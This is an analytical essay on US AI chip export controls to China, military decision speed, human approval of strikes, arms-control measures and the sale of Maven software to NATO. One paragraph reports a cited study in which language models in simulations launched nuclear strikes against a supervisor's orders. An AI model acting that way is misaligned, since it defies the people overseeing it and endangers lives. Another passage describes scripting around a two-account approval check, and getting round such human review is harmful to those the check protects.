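Export controls exploit a rival's dependence on foreign suppliers. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that regulates sales abroad, restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. One of its reasons, given in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), was that China was using advanced computing to improve "the speed and accuracy of its military decision making", as well as its planning, logistics and autonomous systems for tasks such as jamming. The bureau gave no figures for how much faster or more accurate the decisions had become. Its other reasons included nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles and surveillance.

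The export controls cover all of China. China's policy of military-civil fusion ties civilian companies to the armed forces, and the Bureau of Industry and Security argued in 2022 that this makes it hard to tell which goods will end up in military use. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) described a broader Chinese aim of using AI models to surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies.

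The argument about decisions depends on four premises:

1. Advanced chips make military AI better.
2. Better military AI speeds up decisions.
3. The side that decides faster gains an advantage.
4. Controls keep the chips from Chinese forces.

### How much computing does targeting software need?

Finding objects in drone video doesn't take many chips. Suppose a detection model needs a trillion operations per frame and processes ten frames a second, so each video feed needs 10 trillion operations a second. Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip, can do almost 2,000 trillion simple operations a second at best and perhaps 600 trillion in practice. One chip could then process about 60 feeds, and a force with 1,000 drones in the air would need 17 chips.

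Language models need more computing power. A model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) uses about 200 billion operations for each word it reads. If 10,000 reports of 1,000 words each arrive at a headquarters overnight, one H200 chip could process them in about an hour. If AI agents reread every report a hundred times to check different questions, the headquarters would need a hundred chips to finish in the same time.

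Training takes far more computing than either. If a strong language model takes 10²⁵ operations to train, 10,000 H200s could do it in about a month, while 750 would need over a year. But Chinese forces don't have to train such a model themselves, because companies such as Alibaba publish models that anyone can download. These models work as well in a bunker as in a civilian data centre.

So the first premise holds for training the best models and for running agents in large numbers. It is weak for the kind of detection Project Maven began with in 2017, which ran on the chips of that time. China could run similar software on chips it bought before October 2022 or on chips Huawei designs. Little public evidence shows how many chips the Chinese armed forces have, but a targeting system needs so few that a shortage seems unlikely.

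### What nine minutes are worth

The US record partly supports the idea that AI speeds decisions. Software shortened individual steps in the war with Iran, but aircraft and weapons probably limited the number of strikes. Chinese forces would have their own bottlenecks, and how much a faster step helps depends on the target.

Suppose a Chinese satellite photographs a US destroyer. The image takes 20 minutes to reach a command post, analysts and software take 10 to identify the ship, a commander takes 15 to decide, and a missile takes 15 to arrive. In that hour, the destroyer could travel 56 kilometres in any direction at 30 knots. If better AI cuts identification from 10 minutes to 1, the distance falls to 47 kilometres and the area the missile may have to search shrinks by 28 percent. The nine minutes saved would matter much less against an airfield, which doesn't move.

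The attacker could gain more by removing the commander from the decision. If it also cut the commander's 15 minutes, the destroyer would have time to travel only 33 kilometres, and the search area would be 64 percent smaller than at the start. The attacker wouldn't need a chip to save that time, but it would have to be willing to fire based on the software's output alone.

Speed is also of little use if the answer is wrong and a missile is wasted on a container ship. The bureau's 2022 rationale mentioned accuracy too, which may be its stronger argument. More computing in training can produce a model that makes fewer mistakes, even if it identifies ships no faster.

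### What Chinese companies can buy or rent in December 2026

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 does about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

For three years the bureau reviewed most applications to sell such chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them. It switched to case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth in a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026). An independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen remote users, and the exporter must certify that the sale doesn't break the separate controls on military users. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what US customers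 have received.

If US customers had received a million H200s, Chinese customers could receive 500,000. If one in a thousand of those reached a military command, the command would have 500 chips, enough for 30,000 drone feeds under the assumptions above. The bureau wrote that the conditions were meant to keep China's advanced computing from exceeding US capabilities or supply. Keeping a lead over China is a more modest goal than denying it the chips.

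In May the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters that they still needed licences to supply Chinese-headquartered companies, including subsidiaries in other countries. But Chinese companies could also rent computing from foreign data centres that belonged to someone else. A rule in force since 19 November deals with this. Commerce issued it, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.)

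The new rule requires exporters to get a licence to supply chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold for "significant" as a combined TPP of 12 million, at one site or across linked sites. That is about 750 H200s. Data centres that already provided more have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. In those 90 days, a customer renting 10,000 H200s could complete about three training runs of the size described above.

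| Route for a Chinese company | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Buy H200-class chips for use in China | Case-by-case review, with conditions |
| Buy chips above the January limits | Presumption of denial |
| Buy through a subsidiary in a third country | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Rent more than about 750 H200s from a foreign data centre | Licence needed, case-by-case review |
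| Rent fewer than that | No licence needed under the remote-access rule |

The second and third rows are stricter than the fourth, so a Chinese company may find it easier to get approval to rent many chips abroad than to own them there. The rule also requires licences for most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be passed on. It formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which nobody enforced, including its control on exporting model weights, the files that contain what a model has learned. The United States therefore restricts the chips used for training more tightly than the trained models.

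The threshold suits the stated aim of stopping companies from training advanced models. It would do little to prevent ordinary target detection, but a Chinese command would be very unlikely to run wartime targeting in a data centre in Malaysia, because the owner could cut it off. The rule is more likely to affect Chinese military decisions by slowing the development of civilian models that the armed forces later adopt.

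The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation as examples of the military danger, but not faster decisions. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers, are exempt because the bureau considers them less of a threat. But these systems can run on the same chips as software that ranks military targets, so enforcement depends on data centres knowing what their customers are doing.

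Congress may tighten the rules. The House's defence bill of 8 December includes the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act, which would limit exports of chips and chipmaking machines, according to *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Officials already presume denial for chips above the January limits, so for those chips the act would mainly stop the administration from reversing that policy. None of these acts was law when the House text came out, but Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the controls within days.

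The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. Export controls probably greatly reduce the computing power available to Chinese AI companies and may delay their best models. But they can't reliably keep a few hundred chips away from a government that wants them for its armed forces.

### When the opponent's machine decides last

As long as Chinese officers approve each strike, export controls affect how quickly those officers get information and how good it is. In the destroyer example, the US Navy gains up to nine minutes. That helps in a war but has little effect on the chance of one starting by accident.

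If Chinese forces let machines fire without human approval, chip controls might also affect the risk of a mistaken shot. Suppose US and Chinese ships have 100 tense encounters in a year. In each, the software on a Chinese ship has a 1 percent chance of mistaking a harmless move for an attack, and a person who must approve the shot catches 80 percent of those mistakes. Suppose also that worse chips lead to worse models, which double the software's error rate. The table shows the chance of at least one mistaken shot during the year.

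| | Person decides last | Machine decides last |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips (1% error rate) | 18% | 63% |
| Worse chips (2% error rate) | 33% | 87% |

With these invented numbers, taking chips away makes an accident more likely if nothing else changes. Controls lower the risk, from 63 percent to 33, only if they stop the opponent from delegating decisions to AI, for example because its commanders don't trust the weaker software. If the opponent would have kept a person in charge but delegates to make up for lost time, controls raise the risk from 18 percent to 87. Their effect on accidents depends much more on whether the opponent delegates than on the error rate.

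Better chips may not even make an AI system more cautious. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 language models in simulated settings. Models engaged in catastrophic behaviour without instruction, some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not remove the problem. Newer models have replaced those 12, and a ship's defences don't run on such models, but the study is still a reason not to assume that more computing power makes AI more restrained.

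A mistaken shot does not have to lead to war either. After the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the United States and Iran avoided a wider conflict. The table also leaves out wars that leaders start on purpose. A Chinese government with better military AI might be more willing to use force over Taiwan, and a supporter of export controls could reasonably think that this danger outweighs that of all the accidents.

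### Would a side that falls behind delegate more?

The worry is that export controls could lead China to drop human approval to make up for weaker chips. Suppose US software takes one minute to process a threat and a US officer takes three to approve the response. Chinese software on weaker chips takes three minutes, and a Chinese officer also takes three. The Chinese side is two minutes slower, but without the officer it would be a minute faster than the US. It could make that change overnight, even if it can't buy better chips.

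Fujimoto and Benz describe a similar pattern in nuclear history, though they don't apply it to chips. Early on, the US tried to lock in a lead over the Soviet Union. As the gap closed, both sides looked for new advantages, such as putting several warheads on one missile. These made the balance less stable until treaties limited some of them. The last US-Russian treaty limiting warheads, New START, expired in February 2026.

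Chip controls may not have much effect on delegation, however. Commanders who know that their software is poor have a good reason to keep checking it. The side that is ahead is also tempted to delegate, because approval looks like a waste of time when the software is almost always right. In Ukraine, companies gave drones the ability to finish an attack alone because of jamming, not because of a shortage of data-centre chips.

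A drone that picks its own target doesn't need a controlled chip. A chip that does 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second could run the detection model described earlier, and its total processing performance (TPP) is 800. The main US control starts at 4,800. Chip controls therefore affect planning tools and agents, which shape the first decision, more than they affect small weapons that make the last one.

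China's Communist Party keeps close control over the armed forces and may dislike giving a launch decision to software. But leaders who distrust their own officers might prefer a machine that follows rules they have set.

For most strikes, the risk of falling behind seems a weak reason to remove the human. It is a stronger reason in air and missile defence at sea, where crews have only seconds to respond and automatic modes have existed for decades. That supports talking to China about automatic modes while the export controls stay in place. It is hardly a reason to sell China more chips, since faster data-centre chips wouldn't give crews more time to respond to an incoming missile.

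### Wanting a rival to keep human control

States usually want their rivals' weapons to work badly, but they have an interest in their rivals keeping control of those weapons. In 1962 a US defence official publicly described the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, partly hoping that the Soviet Union would adopt something similar. Fujimoto and Benz trace the principle to the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that even enemies can both gain from an agreement because war isn't a zero-sum game.

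By the same reasoning, the United States and China should each want the other's officers to have good displays, enough time, and the power to abort. But human control can also slow a military down, so if a US diplomat recommends it, Chinese officers may suspect that the United States really wants to gain the nine minutes.

Each side would also want proof, which is much harder to get for AI than it was for missiles. Two Soviet missiles, the SS-20 and the SS-25, looked the same from the outside, but a 1987 treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Fujimoto and Benz point out that there is no comparable test for AI that experts on both sides would accept. An inspector could watch an officer press "approve" without knowing whether the system needed that approval to act, or whether it would still need it after an update that night.

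Fujimoto and Benz list other ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. Private companies lead its development, small laboratories can make advances, and the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They suggest it may be too early for formal arms control and point to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness instead of fixed limits. For example, the two navies could agree not to use automatic fire near each other's ships in peacetime. Neither could see whether the other's ships were in automatic mode, but each could ask for an explanation after an incident, and officers on both sides would at least have an order to follow.

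Fujimoto and Benz also mention a harsher idea, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any rival that tried. Nobody would need to verify who approves a strike. But an attack on a data centre could itself start the war that human control is supposed to prevent.

The widest agreement so far is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but it isn't legally binding. Endorsing states say they will test military AI rigorously, give it well-defined uses, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. They also promise to train people to understand a system's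 limits and to reduce automation bias.

That last promise is useful because it covers decision-support software as well as weapons, so it goes further than the Pentagon's own directive. The declaration is looser about the last decision. It calls for a responsible human chain of command but doesn't require a person to approve each attack, so a state could let a ship's defences fire automatically and still comply. It has no inspections, and China and Russia haven't endorsed it. The closest thing the United States and China have to a shared rule is their 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

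### Selling Maven to allies

The United States exports the decision software itself to allies. In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's operations. The Pentagon has reason to want such sales because CJADC2, its programme for linking sensors and commanders across the services, includes key allies so that their systems can work together.

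The contract is not public, so the table gives the most likely division of control, based on how the US version works and how NATO commands its forces.

| Element | Who probably controls it | What the seller could check |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and language models | Palantir and its suppliers build them; NATO decides when to install them | Which version is running, if NATO reports it |
| Data | Each ally decides what to share | Very little |
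| Workflow and permissions | NATO staff | The settings, if the contract allows an audit |
| Approval of a strike | NATO commanders, within limits the allies set | Almost nothing without the logs |

Suppose the covered truck from earlier sections is now in eastern Europe. A Dutch drone films it, a model from a US supplier labels it a launcher, and a NATO officer nominates it. The only aircraft in range is Danish. In coalition air campaigns, a national representative can refuse to let their country's aircraft attack a target, and the Danish representative refuses because someone may be living in the building beside the truck. Denmark keeps the last decision about its own aircraft. But a model that missed the truck would have missed it for every ally that relied on the system.

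An ally also has less "decision sovereignty" than the Pentagon had with Claude, because both a foreign company and a foreign government could withhold the next update. NATO's arrangement is a mild case of this dependence. The officer who heads Allied Command Operations is always an American who also leads US European Command. This may worry European governments that want to be able to act without Washington more than it reassures them.

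The US would find it hard to know what a buyer does with the software. US inspectors can count exported missiles by serial number, and the January chip rule also relies on checks that people can make before shipment, such as a laboratory's measurement of the chip. A promise that a human will review every target is harder to check. The seller could make the software require approvals from two accounts, but a buyer in a hurry could write a short program to click for one of them. This might show up in the logs, for example if one account approved every target after exactly two seconds, but few governments would show their targeting logs to a foreign supplier.

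A seller can also set more practical conditions. Before delivery, it can require training, agreed tests, and a way for the buyer to turn off a model that is performing badly. Most NATO members have already endorsed these in the Political Declaration. After delivery, joint exercises would let US officers see how allied staff handle a wrong nomination. Such conditions matter more when the buyer is outside NATO and fighting an insurgency in its own towns, because American officers may never be present there.

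If a buyer breaks its promises, the seller can stop sending updates. The models would slowly get worse as terrain and equipment changed, but the map and the approval queue would keep working. Shutting the system down remotely would be quicker, but few allies would buy a command system that Washington could turn off during a war.
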